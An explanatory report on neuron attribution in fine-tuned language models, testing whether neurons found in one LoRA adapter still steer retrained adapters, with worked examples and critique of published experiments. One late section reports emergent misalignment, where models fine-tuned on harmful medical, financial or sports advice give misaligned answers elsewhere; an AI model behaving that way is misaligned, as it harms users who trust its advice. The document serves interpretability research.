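# Do neuron attributions from one fine-tuning run hold for retrained adapters and other tasks?

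## What is a neuron attribution, and what does it mean for one to transfer?

Neuron attribution is a group of interpretability methods that link a neural network's behaviour to specific units inside it. Each method scores every unit by how closely it is tied to a given behaviour, such as refusing a request or repeating a memorised answer. Researchers use the scores to decide which units of a language model to examine, delete, or adjust while the model runs.

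Many of these studies begin with fine-tuning, in which researchers train a pretrained model further on a narrower set of examples. They fine-tune once, score the neurons, and find some whose activity correlates with a behaviour. One run cannot show that the model has a reusable part for that behaviour, because the researchers might have found different neurons in a second run with other random choices, or on another task. Researchers also use the word "neuron" for at least three different objects.

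### Three objects called a neuron

The language models in this report are transformers, which are stacks of layers. The model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes a list of numbers for each token, called the hidden state, from layer to layer. Each layer contains an attention block, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. The feed-forward block expands the hidden state into a longer list, applies a nonlinear function, and compresses the result back to the original length.

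In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) count the entries of that longer list, the hidden units of the feed-forward block, as neurons. Each of the five models they compare has between 229,376 and 350,208 of these neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) also work with feed-forward neurons in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, and report that about 100 are enough to control a model's behaviour on a standard test of subject-verb agreement.

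*Neuron-Level Differentiation of Memorization and Generalization in Large Language Models* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) uses "neuron" to mean one coordinate of a layer's output, read after the feed-forward block. The paper describes modifying the "weights" of neurons, but the formula in its supplement changes hidden-state values, not the weights. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (Eswar, Seth and colleagues, 2026) uses "neuron" to mean a row of a weight matrix, which contains all the weights that produce a single output number. It removes a neuron by setting its row to zero, which alters the stored model.

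These objects are only partly related. Each row of the feed-forward block's expanding matrix feeds one hidden unit, and each row of its compressing matrix feeds one coordinate of the block's output. Rows of the attention block's query matrix correspond to neither. Llama-3.2-3B has 3,072 output coordinates per layer, and a hidden unit generally writes to many of them at once, so a finding about coordinates is not direct evidence about hidden units.

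### How the scores work

Suppose a model answers some prompts by recalling a fixed answer (memorisation) and others by working the answer out (generalisation). We record the activity of two neurons on three prompts of each kind. Neuron 7 has activities of 1.8, 2.0 and 2.2 on the generalisation prompts and 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2 on the memorisation prompts. Neuron 12 has activities of 1, 5 and 9 on the generalisation prompts and −2, 2 and 6 on the memorisation prompts.

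The simplest score is the neuron-wise mean difference (NMD), the neuron's average activity under one behaviour minus its average under the other. For neuron 7 this is 2.0 − 1.0 = 1.0, and for neuron 12 it is 5 − 2 = 3.0. Correlation also takes the spread of activity into account. With generalisation labelled 1 and memorisation labelled 0, the Pearson correlation between activity and label is 0.95 for neuron 7 and 0.42 for neuron 12, which reverses their order under NMD. When the two groups are the same size, the correlation equals the mean difference divided by twice the standard deviation of the neuron's activity over all prompts, so a noisy neuron can have a large mean difference and still correlate weakly.

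Neither score involves the model's output. A causal score estimates how the output would change if the neuron's activity were different. Researchers can measure this directly with activation patching, in which they run the model on two inputs, copy one neuron's activity from one run into the other, and record the change in the output. This takes a separate run for every neuron, so they usually estimate the effect from the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes for a tiny change in the neuron's activity.

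Gradients can misjudge a neuron's effect where the response levels off. Suppose the score of the worked-out answer rises by 2 for each unit of activity in neuron 7 until that activity reaches 1.5, then stays flat. Moving neuron 7 from 1.0 to 2.0 raises the score by 1. But the slope at 2.0 is zero, so multiplying it by the change in activity gives an estimate of 0. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives an example of the same failure in a one-variable network whose output rises from 0 to 1 while its gradient at the end point is 0.

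Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the slope along a straight line from a baseline x′ to the actual input x and multiplies the average by the change:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dt

For neuron 7, the slope is 2 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so the average is 1 and the score is 1, which matches the true effect. Sundararajan and colleagues define the method for a network's inputs, whose scores add up to the total change in output, a property they call completeness. Li and Subramani use a version for internal units that samples the slope at five points. If neuron 7's activity rises evenly along the path, the samples are at activities of 1.0, 1.2, 1.4, 1.6 and 1.8, and the estimated score is 1.2.

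Layer-wise relevance propagation divides the output's value among the units in earlier layers, working backwards one layer at a time. In the simplest case, a unit that received 2 from one neuron and 1 from another passes two thirds of its share back to the first. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) gives the rule that the shares in each layer sum to the output score being explained. *CRANE* (2026) scores feed-forward neurons this way for every token, then combines the tokens into one value per prompt. A variant, relevance patching, multiplies the change in a neuron's activity by a relevance signal where other methods would use the gradient. In Li and Subramani's version, neuron 7 would score 2 because they compute the signal at the memorisation end of the path, before the response levels off.

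| Score | Neuron 7 | Neuron 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Correlation with the label | 0.95 | 0.42 |
| Gradient at the generalisation end × change | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, exact | 1.0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, five points | 1.2 | 0 |
| Relevance patching | 2.0 | 0 |
| Actual effect of the change | 1.0 | 0 |

Researchers test whether a score is meaningful by intervening on the neurons it identifies. Ablation removes a neuron's contribution by replacing its activity with zero, with its average over some reference inputs (mean ablation), or with its value on a different input (resample ablation). Zero isn't necessarily a neutral state for a neuron, so Li and Subramani repeated their tests with mean ablation. For neurons, the accuracy losses under zero and mean ablation had correlations between 0.80 and 0.98.

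Steering changes activations while the model runs in order to change its output. Huang and colleagues select the neurons with the strongest correlations and shift each one by

hᵢ ← hᵢ + c · sign(ρᵢ) · |NMDᵢ|

where hᵢ is the neuron's activity, ρᵢ its correlation with the target behaviour, and c a strength that the researchers tune. The correlation thus decides which neurons move and the mean difference decides how far. With c = 2, neuron 7 would go from 1.0 to 3.0. Neuron 12, had it made the selection, would move by 6 and change nothing.

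### What a new seed changes

Fine-tuning all of a large model's weights is expensive. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves them alone and trains a small addition, the adapter. For a weight matrix W and an input x, *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) gives the output as

y = Wx + (α/r) · B(Ax)

W stays frozen. Matrix A reduces the input to r numbers, B expands those r numbers to the size of the output, and α is a fixed scaling factor. The rank r is small. If W is a square matrix of width 3,072 and r is 8, the adapter has 49,152 trainable numbers, while W has about 9.4 million entries. The base model is the pretrained model with its frozen weights.

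At the start of training, B is all zeros, so BA is zero and the adapted model behaves exactly like the base model. A starts with random values, which are Gaussian as *AILoRA* (2025) describes it and uniform by default in the library that Hugging Face's *LoRA* page documents. Alternatively, B can be random and A zero. Hayou, Ghosh and Yu (2024) show in *The Impact of Initialization on LoRA Finetuning Dynamics* that the two schemes train differently, even though the model starts from the same function in both.

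A seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices. A new seed changes A's starting values, the order of the training examples, and which inputs dropout randomly sets to zero during training. PyTorch's LoRA code applies dropout just before A. If a program generates training examples during the run, a new seed may change the examples too, unless the researchers control for that.

The starting values of A matter from the first update. While B is zero, A receives no gradient, so only B changes. Under plain gradient descent, the first change to the layer is proportional to −G·AᵀA, where G is the gradient that W would have received if it were trainable. At first, the adapter can therefore respond only to the r input directions that A captures, and a different seed gives different directions. Later updates also change A, so the two runs may or may not end with similar adapters.

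A retrained adapter is one trained again on the same base model, data and settings, with only the seed changed. W stays the same, so neuron 7 has the same frozen weights in the original and retrained models, but its activity can still differ. If the adapters sit on the attention block's query and value matrices, as they usually do, the feed-forward weights don't change, but every feed-forward block after the first adapter receives altered input.

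### Three claims about transfer

A researcher with two adapters might claim that scoring the second selects the same neurons as scoring the first. The usual measure of this overlap is the Jaccard index, the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least one. Two sets of 100 neurons with 50 in common have an index of 50/150, or 0.33. The index is lower than one might expect, since for sets of equal size, a value of 0.05 means that nearly one in ten of each set's neurons is shared. The overlap expected by chance depends on the size of the sets and of the pool they are drawn from.

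Effect transfer is the separate claim that intervening in the second run on the neurons selected in the first changes the behaviour as intended. Huang and colleagues test this for retrained adapters, but they do not report which neurons would have been selected afresh in those adapters.

A neuron's effect can transfer even when the top-ranked neurons from two runs don't overlap. Suppose neurons 7 and 30 both feed the same answer, and pushing either one is enough to change it. After one run, neuron 7 varies more between the two behaviours, and after the other run, neuron 30 does. If the researcher keeps only the top neuron each time, the Jaccard index is 0, yet pushing neuron 7 still works in the second model. Eswar and colleagues found similar redundancy in real models when they looked for rows whose removal makes a model refuse harmful requests. The top 1% of rows by integrated gradients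 and the top 1% by relevance propagation had a Jaccard index of 0.03 to 0.06. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing either set still raised refusal on hate and crime prompts to 82% or more. They varied the scoring method and not the seed, so the result shows that this can happen but not how often retraining causes it.

Two runs can also select the same neurons when those neurons have no effect. In the example above, neuron 12 has the larger mean difference. If that is also true in the retrained model, selection by mean difference will pick neuron 12 both times. The index is then 1, even though steering neuron 12 does nothing in either model. Eswar and colleagues found a similar problem when they ranked rows by average activity. The rankings from 8 and from 128 text samples were almost identical (a rank correlation of 0.994), so they deleted the bottom 30% of rows, which should have been the safest to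 remove. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, reached 139,874, compared with 98 for the corresponding deletion by integrated gradients. This test again compared text samples rather than seeds, but it shows that a repeatable ranking can be a poor guide to what the neurons do.

The remaining claim is that the neurons also matter for another task. A positive result could mean that the tasks share a mechanism, or that the neurons are general machinery that almost any task needs. Distinguishing these requires a measure of specificity, such as how much more performance on a task drops when its own neurons are ablated than when neurons selected for other tasks are ablated.

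### Four things to redo, and four kinds of artifact

An artifact here is a finding that exists only because of some incidental feature of how the researchers obtained it. Which features count as incidental depends on what the researchers redo.

The test of transfer that takes the least compute is to repeat the attribution on a new sample of prompts with the same model. If the selected neurons change, the first list was an artifact of sampling. Li and Subramani scored feed-forward neurons separately on each of 1,000 examples per task, kept the top 10% each time, and looked for neurons that recurred in at least half of the examples. In the median case, these neurons made up only about 4% of those kept for an example. Attributions from a handful of prompts may therefore reflect the prompts more than the task.

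Retraining the adapter tests whether an attribution is an artifact of one run, caused by the initial values of A or the order of the data. Because the base model is frozen, neuron indices remain comparable across runs.

That convenience disappears when researchers pretrain the base model again. Swapping hidden units 7 and 12 in a feed-forward block, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, changes the numbering but not the function the network computes. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that training can reach different parameters for the same function depending on initialisation, and they require attributions to agree when this happens. Integrated gradients meets this requirement for a network's inputs, but it cannot do so for hidden neurons, because they are part of what differs between the networks. Researchers can still look for neurons with similar roles across independently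 pretrained models, but a list of neuron numbers from one model has no meaning in another.

Finally, changing the task tests whether the attribution is an artifact of the task or its dataset, such as a quirk of the wording that separates the two behaviours. The scoring method has to stay the same throughout these comparisons, because a change of method can look like instability in the model. When Li and Subramani applied integrated gradients and relevance patching to the same models and tasks, the resulting sets of neurons had a Jaccard index of only 0.16.

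Huang and colleagues use "artifact" for both patterns specific to an initialisation and patterns specific to a dataset. Retraining an adapter on the same data can only test for the first kind. If a regularity in the dataset correlates with the behaviour, training can pick it up under every seed, and the neurons that respond to it will look stable across seeds.

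## Do neurons found in one adapter still steer a retrained adapter?

Neuron studies of fine-tuned models often test only one adapter. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of LoRA-Adapted Language Models for Nuclear Reactor Safety Applications*, Lee (2025) trained an adapter for a small model, Gemma-3-1b-it, on questions about boiling water reactors. Lee then picked six neurons, the coordinates of the last feed-forward block's output whose average activity had changed most, and set them to zero. The average BLEU score, which measures how closely an answer's wording matches a reference, fell from 0.150 to 0.139. The base model scored 0.027, so zeroing the six neurons removed about 9% of the adapter's gain. The drop was statistically significant across questions, but the same adapter answered all of them, and a second adapter might have changed six other neurons.

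Huang and colleagues tested this possibility for memorisation and generalisation. They selected neurons in one adapter, trained a second adapter from a different seed, and steered the second using the same neurons. The first version of their paper, *Think or Remember?* (Fu, Tu and colleagues, 2024), covered only GPT-2 models. A 2025 revision added a larger model and the retraining test, and the November 2025 EMNLP conference version added a further control.

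### Two tasks, each with two possible answers

To distinguish memorisation from generalisation, the researchers needed prompts on which the two lead to different answers. Each prompt in their inference task lists short statements, for example that Rose is an eagle, Rose is crimson and Vicky is an eagle, and then asks for Vicky's colour. The statements imply crimson, but the training data tied Vicky's name to another colour, say red. The model has generalised if it answers "crimson" and memorised if it answers "red".

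In the addition task, the model adds four numbers between 1 and 999. During training, whenever the third and fourth numbers formed one of ten specific pairs, the target was a fixed random string instead of the sum. At test time, the researchers combine these pairs with new first and second numbers, and the model gives either the correct sum or the memorised string.

Huang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA 3.2-3B with a rank-8 adapter on the query and value matrices, using 30 passes through the data for the inference task and 50 for addition. They needed the same model to produce both memorised and worked-out answers, so they kept the checkpoint that best balanced the two.

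Fu and colleagues then looked for pairs of prompts that differ trivially but get different kinds of answer. For inference they shuffled the statements, and for addition they swapped the first two numbers. Neither change affects the correct answer, and neither usually changed the model's behaviour. In the GPT-2 models, the kind of answer switched in only about 11% of inference cases and 8.5% of addition cases. Because they could generate unlimited prompts, they still collected 13,000 switched pairs for LLaMA on inference and 6,500 on addition.

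This design removes most differences in wording, so the remaining difference in activity should mainly reflect the behaviour. But the neurons also come from prompts on which the model is nearly undecided. Neurons that change the answer on such prompts may differ from those that matter when the model recalls an answer confidently.

The researchers used these pairs to rank the coordinates of the layers' outputs by correlation, then shifted the top ones in proportion to their mean differences. LLaMA 3.2-3B has 86,016 such coordinates across its 28 layers, so the top 5% is about 4,300 neurons. If a neuron's activity is on average 0.2 higher during generalisation and the strength c is 5, the researchers raise its activity by 1.0 to encourage generalisation or lower it by 1.0 to encourage memorisation.

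### Steering the retrained adapters

For each task, Huang and colleagues describe one adapter retrained with the same data and settings but a new seed. They took prompts that the model answered with one behaviour, steered it towards the other behaviour, and counted how many answers switched. They classified answers that matched neither behaviour as "Other".

| Task and target behaviour | Adapter | Switched | Did not switch | Other |
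|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference, towards generalisation | Original | 65.9% | 19.5% | 14.6% |
| | Retrained | 62.5% | 35.7% | 1.8% |
| Inference, towards memorisation | Original | 50.9% | 19.3% | 29.8% |
| | Retrained | 54.8% | 38.1% | 7.1% |
| Addition, towards generalisation | Original | 92.3% | 0% | 7.7% |
| | Retrained | 77.1% | 22.9% | 0% |
| Addition, towards memorisation | Original | 66.7% | 0% | 33.3% |
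| | Retrained | 57.4% | 40.7% | 1.9% |

Huang and colleagues conclude that the neurons are "not merely artifacts of a single training run" and hold for adapters with other starting values. They consider this consistent with a separate analysis, in which the differences between the two behaviours appeared mostly in the frozen base model. Shifting the original neurons in another adapter switched more than half of the answers in every case, which supports their conclusion. If the neurons had been a by-product of one adapter's random starting values, the shift should have had little effect.

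In all four comparisons, steering left more answers unchanged after retraining, and fewer fell under "Other". The researchers steered the retrained adapters less strongly, which would have this effect. On inference they lowered the strength c from 5 to 3, and on addition they kept c at 1 but shifted the top 5% of neurons instead of the top 10%. More answers could also stay unchanged if the neurons suit the new adapter less well. Because the seed and the settings changed together, the results cannot separate these explanations.

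The change of settings may also have inflated the success rates. Huang and colleagues say they chose the share of neurons and the strength by grid search, which means trying a range of combinations and keeping the one that works best. They don't mention a separate set of prompts for this search, and searching on the prompts they report would make the success rates too high. Suppose 12 combinations each have a true success rate of 50%, and each is tested on its own independent set of 50 prompts. The best of the 12 will on average show a little over 60%. If all 12 were tested on the same prompts, their results would be correlated, which shrinks the bias but doesn't remove it.

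### How many prompts lie behind the percentages

Huang and colleagues do not report the number of test prompts in the steering experiments, so the counts in the table are reconstructed from the rounded percentages. The three shares in each row must all correspond to whole numbers of prompts, which limits the possible totals. For steering towards generalisation in the original inference adapter, the smallest total that fits is 41, split into 27, 8 and 6. The table gives the smallest count that fits each success rate and its row, with a 95% Wilson interval, which works reasonably well for small samples.

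| Task and target behaviour | Original adapter | Retrained adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Inference, towards generalisation | 27 of 41 (51–78%) | 35 of 56 (49–74%) |
| Inference, towards memorisation | 29 of 57 (38–63%) | 23 of 42 (40–69%) |
| Addition, towards generalisation | 12 of 13 (67–99%) | 27 of 35 (61–88%) |
| Addition, towards memorisation | 2 of 3 (21–94%) | 31 of 54 (44–70%) |

Larger totals also fit the percentages. A split of two thirds to one third fits any multiple of three, so the researchers probably used more than three prompts there. But fewer than one in ten possible three-way percentage splits fit a total of 57 or below, and all eight rows do. That would be a strange coincidence if the true totals were in the thousands.

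If the counts are right, the fall from 92.3% to 77.1% on addition could easily be chance, and the apparent stability on inference could be too. The inference result went from 27 of 41 to 35 of 56, a fall of about 3 percentage points, but the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 23 points to a rise of about 16.

These intervals account for the random choice of prompts but not for differences between adapters trained with different seeds, which can't be estimated from a single retrained adapter per task. Testing more prompts would only have made the estimates for the same adapters more precise.

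### What a fresh selection would have added

Huang and colleagues did not score the neurons again in the retrained adapters, so we don't know how much a new selection would overlap with the original. Two random selections of 4,300 neurons out of 86,016 would share about 215, for a Jaccard index of 0.026. The real index could be close to that or close to 1. Successful steering doesn't show which, because redundant neurons can produce the same effect.

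Selecting neurons afresh in the retrained adapter would also have provided a baseline for the success rates. The retrained inference adapter switched to generalisation in 62.5% of cases when the researchers shifted the old neurons. If its own top neurons had achieved 65%, the old ones would be nearly as effective, whereas a rate of 95% would make them a poor substitute. The original adapter is an imperfect baseline because a new seed may produce a model that is easier or harder to steer, whichever neurons one shifts.

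The neurons used in the transfer came from the original adapter, but it is also unclear from the description whether the mean differences that set the size of each shift did. Recalculating them on the retrained adapter would add information from the new run to a test meant to evaluate the old one.

### The random baseline

To check that the choice of neurons mattered, Huang and colleagues also shifted random neurons in the retrained adapters. They shifted the same number of neurons as in the original intervention, each by an amount drawn uniformly between −v and v, where v is the largest shift in that intervention. No answers switched, which they take as evidence that arbitrary disturbance doesn't explain their results.

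However, every output under this baseline fell under "Other" on both tasks. The random shifts disrupted the model so much that it could no longer give either answer, so it couldn't switch from one to the other, whichever neurons the researchers picked. The baseline therefore shows that this disturbance was too strong, but not what a weaker one would have done.

The sizes of the shifts probably explain the damage. Suppose the real intervention moves 99 neurons by 0.1 and one by 2, for an average shift of about 0.12. The baseline moves 100 neurons by random amounts between −2 and 2, so the average size of its shifts is 1.0, more than eight times as large. The combined shift, measured as the square root of the sum of squares, is about 2.2 for the real intervention and about 11.5 for the baseline.

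The paper does not report the distribution of real shifts, so the size of the mismatch is unknown. The average sizes would agree only if the average real shift were half the largest one. That seems unlikely, because Huang and colleagues found very small mean differences in the early layers and clusters of large ones in the deeper layers.

The November 2025 version includes a better control, but only for the original models. The researchers reassigned the real shifts to randomly chosen neurons, which keeps the combined size of the shifts the same. This version also adds a third task, in which the model decodes a string of letters unless the string ends in one of ten memorised sequences. The researchers report no retrained adapter for this task.

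| Model and task | Target behaviour | Switched, selected neurons | Switched, random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, inference | Generalisation | 83.7% | 8.4% |
| | Memorisation | 35.8% | 2.3% |
| GPT-2, addition | Generalisation | 70.3% | 6.3% |
| | Memorisation | 67.6% | 0% |
| LLaMA, inference | Generalisation | 65.9% | 73.2% |
| | Memorisation | 50.9% | 1.8% |
| LLaMA, addition | Generalisation | 92.3% | 0% (all Other) |
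| | Memorisation | 66.7% | 0% (all Other) |
| LLaMA, decoding | Generalisation | 30.8% | 25.6% |
| | Memorisation | 29.4% | 0% |

In GPT-2, the selected neurons did far better than random ones in every case. But the researchers trained GPT-2 from scratch, so they could not have reused the list of neuron numbers in a second run.

But in LLaMA, the model they did retrain, random neurons moved the model to generalisation slightly more often than the selected ones did on inference (the percentages fit 30 and 27 prompts out of 41), and the two were close on decoding. Almost any disturbance of this size seems to make LLaMA work out the correct answer instead of giving the memorised one. The 62.5% in the retrained inference adapter is weak evidence that the original neurons still have a special role, because random neurons might have done as well there too.

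Huang and colleagues interpret the control similarly, describing generalisation as the model's more robust default state and memorisation as fragile. They base this partly on GPT-2, writing that only 8.4% of its inference answers stayed with memorisation under random shifts. But their table shows that 86.8% stayed and 8.4% switched to generalisation, so the evidence that memorisation is fragile comes from LLaMA.

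The addition results are harder to interpret because reassigning the shifts at random produced only "Other" outputs. The placement of the shifts clearly matters, but this control also disrupted the model, possibly because the researchers drew the random neurons from all layers. A shift that is modest for a deep layer can be very large for an early one, where activity is usually smaller, and its effects pass through many more layers. The researchers could have kept each shift within its own layer, or lowered the strength until random shifts left most answers intelligible and compared the two sets of neurons at that strength.

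Random controls also vary from draw to draw. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), a study of attention heads, first used one random set of heads per condition and later drew eight more. The first draw was typical in OLMo 1B but gave the highest value of the nine in Pythia 1B. The study recommends at least five draws whenever a random control has a large or unexpected effect, which seems to include cases where a random set outperforms the selected neurons.

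Steering towards memorisation gives better evidence for the neurons. On inference, the selected neurons in the original adapter succeeded in 50.9% of cases, against only 1.8% for random neurons. In the retrained adapter the selected neurons succeeded in 54.8% of cases, which would be impressive if random neurons did equally badly there. That rate is also too high to be explained by guessing. The main text describes one fixed colour per name, but according to the paper's supplement, each name goes with five of 24 colours. Even if all five count as memorised, a model that names colours at random would succeed 21% of the time, and the interval for the retrained adapter starts at 40%. On addition, 57.4% of answers switched to a memorised string. A damaged model would be unlikely to produce such strings by accident, although steering the neurons may simply make any string of that unusual form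 more likely.

### Has anyone else tried this?

No other study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have selected neurons in one fine-tuned model and then intervened on them in another that differed only in seed. Some related studies measure overlap between seeds, and others test transfer between models that differ in more than the seed.

In *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) selected neurons afresh after each retraining, which the memorisation study did not do, though the behaviour they studied was safety. They compared models before and after safety training, scored each neuron (a hidden unit of the feed-forward blocks) by how much its activity had changed, and selected the top 20,000, or 5.7% of those in Llama2-7b. Copying these neurons' activity from the safety-trained model into the earlier one, token by token, recovered over 90% of the trained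 model's safety. Copying random neurons from the same layers had no effect. When they repeated the training and selection with five seeds, the selected sets overlapped by more than 95%, and the neuron rankings had correlations above 0.95.

This is much stronger evidence of stable selection than anything in Huang and colleagues' paper, but it may not carry over to LoRA. Chen and colleagues used (IA)³, an adapter that multiplies the activity of each unit by a trained factor. These factors normally start at 1 whatever the seed, whereas each new seed gives LoRA a different set of random starting directions. Multiplication also has a larger effect on units that were already very active. A factor of 1.1 changes an activity of 10 by 1.0, but an activity of 0.1 by only 0.01. All five runs share the same base model, so its most active units will tend to rank highly in every run, even if the training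 had little to do with them.

Anyone who repeats the selection in a retrained LoRA adapter will also need to know how much the selected neurons vary when the adapter stays the same. *NeST* (2026) identifies safety neurons with a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's activity. Changing only the probe's seed gave Jaccard indices of 0.63 to 0.74 for Qwen 2.5 and Phi models, apparently because neurons near the selection threshold moved in and out of the selected set. With such a method, an index of 0.7 between two retrained adapters would not be evidence that the adapters differ. Huang and colleagues use a correlation score, which needs no trained probe, so the equivalent check for their method would be to repeat the selection on new prompts.

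Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, tested whether effects transfer between fine-tunes, but for attention heads rather than neurons. Emergent misalignment is the tendency of a model trained on harmful examples in one narrow area to behave badly in unrelated ones. They trained three LoRA adapters for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one each on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations. In each model they ranked 368 heads by how far each moved the base model towards a direction associated with misalignment. Three heads appeared in the top five of all three models.

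They then replaced the output of each model's own top five heads with what those heads produce in the base model. Misaligned answers fell from 38.9% to 22.9% in the medical model, from 50.7% to 12.5% in the financial model, and from 41.7% to 11.1% in the sports model. Doing the same with ten random sets of heads from the same layers left averages of 33.5%, 55.3% and 42.6%. Replacing random heads therefore changed the rates little, and the selected heads had a clearly larger effect in the financial and sports models. Haseeb and Tahir also copied the output of the three shared heads from one fine-tuned model to another. On average, this restored between 59% and 119% of the effect that the receiving model's own heads had on its preference for misaligned answers.

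The three adapters differ in their training data, which is a larger change than a new seed, so the result suggests that some components survive retraining. However, it covers only nine test prompts, and the transplants involve only heads that had already recurred in all three models. They didn't test components that one fine-tune used and the others didn't. Two models could also use the same attention head without using the same neurons, because a single head outputs many numbers.

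Transfer between fine-tunes is also less informative when a neuron matters for everything the model does. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) reports that masking 3 neurons found in Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct raises perplexity from single digits to tens of thousands in both base and instruction-tuned Qwen models. Seven neurons found in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct have an even larger effect across related models. These neurons transfer extremely well, but they aren't specific to any one behaviour. The neurons in the memorisation study are probably not like this, since shifting them in the retrained adapters left at most 7.1% of outputs in the "Other" category.

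A subtler version of the same problem can go undetected even when random units have little effect. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) selected 12 hidden units in Qwen3-0.6B that affect its answers to multiple-choice questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the correct answer's lead by 27%, while zeroing random units from the same layers had almost no effect. On ten new questions, zeroing the selected units reduced the lead by 24%. But replacing their activity with values from other questions changed almost nothing. The units had nearly the same activity on every question, so they supplied a constant signal that the model relied on and showed no sign of holding information about a particular capital.

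Yavuz did not retrain anything, but a constant signal from a frozen base model could easily survive a change of seed. Researchers could check this directly with the paired prompts in the memorisation study, by copying the activity of the selected neurons from the prompt that the model answers from memory into the reworded prompt that it answers by working out. This keeps every shift at a size that occurs naturally. If the answer then switches more often than it does after copying from another worked-out prompt, the neurons carry something specific to memorisation. Repeating the test in a retrained adapter would show whether they still do.

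## Does the shared base model explain why the same neurons keep working?

Neurons from one adapter could still steer a retrained adapter, perhaps because both adapters used the same frozen model. The frozen model might only keep the numbering fixed, so that neuron 7 plays a similar role in both runs while each adapter learns the difference between memorisation and generalisation separately. Or it might already contain that difference before fine-tuning, so that both adapters draw on it. The evidence for the first explanation is better, although Huang and colleagues favour the second.

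### Why neuron numbers survive a new adapter but not a new pretraining run

Models pretrained from different seeds can have the same hidden units in a different order. The coordinates of their hidden states can differ even more, because one model's hidden states can be a rotated version of the other's and hold the same information, as long as the weights that read them are rotated to match.

Suppose a hidden state has two coordinates with values (5, 0), and a later unit reads them with weights (2, 1). The unit receives 5 × 2 + 0 × 1 = 10. Another model might hold the same information as (3, 4) and read it with weights (0.4, 2.2), which gives 3 × 0.4 + 4 × 2.2 = 10. The second model's state and weights are both rotated by about 53 degrees relative to the first's, so the unit receives the same input. But most of the activity is in coordinate 2, whereas in the first model it was all in coordinate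 1.

Rotating the hidden units would change the result, because the feed-forward block applies its nonlinear function to each unit separately. The neurons in the memorisation study are coordinates of layer outputs, which a rotation can mix without changing the result.

McCann (*Polymorphism Is Rotation*, 2026) looked for such rotations in nine Pythia-70m models, small language models with the same architecture and training data but different random seeds. McCann ran pairs of models on the same text and fitted the rotation R that best turned one model's hidden states into the other's. The distance between R and the identity matrix, which represents no rotation, averaged 31.99. For a uniformly random rotation in 512 dimensions, that distance would be about √(2 × 512), or 32.0.

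This distance has a simple meaning for neuron numbers. With d coordinates,

‖R − I‖² = 2d − 2 tr(R)

where I stands for no rotation and tr(R) is the sum of R's diagonal entries. Each diagonal entry measures how well a coordinate matches the coordinate with the same number in the other model. A distance of 31.99 implies an average match of 0.0006, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. Renumbering the coordinates barely helps. The best renumbering leaves a distance of 29.6, which implies an average match of only 0.14, and one could do about as well with a random rotation.

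McCann also trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds hidden states from a few active features, on one model and applied it to the others. In the deeper layers, it did worse than always guessing the average hidden state. After McCann applied the fitted rotation, the autoencoder recovered between 85% and 99% of the variance, depending on the layer.

The rotations may be less random than they look. Noise determines the fit in directions where a model's activity barely varies, so the rotation looks random there. Oddly, the two models' autoencoders also wrote their features in similar directions before any correction, with an average cosine of 0.91 to 0.93 between best matches. Randomly rotated spaces should give less than 0.2. Autoencoders that started from the same random values might match this closely. The models are also tiny by current standards. Still, the uncorrected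 autoencoder clearly failed, which is good evidence that coordinates don't carry over from one pretrained model to another.

A second experiment by McCann suggests how well shared frozen weights can keep coordinates aligned across models. Four two-layer models that track nested brackets took their input and output weights from a fifth model, kept those weights frozen, and learned the weights in between from scratch. The reported distances imply an average match of 0.11 to 0.31 between same-numbered coordinates inside these models, compared with 0.01 to 0.09 for models that shared no weights. A steering vector for nesting depth, which the shared output weights read directly, worked about as well in the other models as in its own. A vector for a signal used only inside the models did not transfer properly. At a strength that had no effect in its own model, it lowered accuracy in the others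 by 18 percentage points.

A LoRA adapter leaves much more of the model unchanged than its input and output layers. In the memorisation study, the adapters changed only the query and value matrices. The key matrices, the feed-forward blocks and the output layer kept their original weights, and all of them take the hidden state as input. An adapter that rotated the hidden state would scramble that input and make the model's answers worse, so there is strong pressure during training to keep the coordinates the same.

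Hidden units correspond slightly better across separately pretrained models, because rotating the hidden state changes a unit's weights but not its activity. Researchers can therefore match units by their activity on the same text. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues did this in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) and found that 1–5% of neurons recurred across five seeds. Wilam's *Representational drift in a code model* (2026) describes a 2025 follow-up by Nandan and colleagues, in which over 80% of such neurons persisted between 100,000 and 300,000 training steps. So a small group of neurons is fairly stable, but most have no close counterpart in a model trained from another seed.

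### Different weights, similar effects

Adapters on the same frozen model can share its coordinates and still have very different weights. In *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding*, Ying, Sun and colleagues (2026) worked with Qwen3-Omni, a model that takes in text, sound and video. They trained rank-16 LoRA adapters for it to predict the brain activity of people watching the sitcom *Friends*. They repeated the training with 15 seeds and compared all 105 pairs of adapters.

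| What the adapters change | Average agreement between two seeds |
|---|---|
| Weights | 0.026 |
| Output of a single adapted module | 0.151 |
| Hidden state after 1 layer | 0.355 |
| Hidden state after 16 layers | 0.595 |
| Hidden state at layer 32, used for prediction | 0.860 |
| Predicted brain activity | 0.934 |

The last figure is a correlation, and the others are cosines, where 0 means that two changes are orthogonal and 1 means that they point in the same direction. The adapters changed the predictions in nearly the same way, although comparing only their weights would suggest that they had learned unrelated things.

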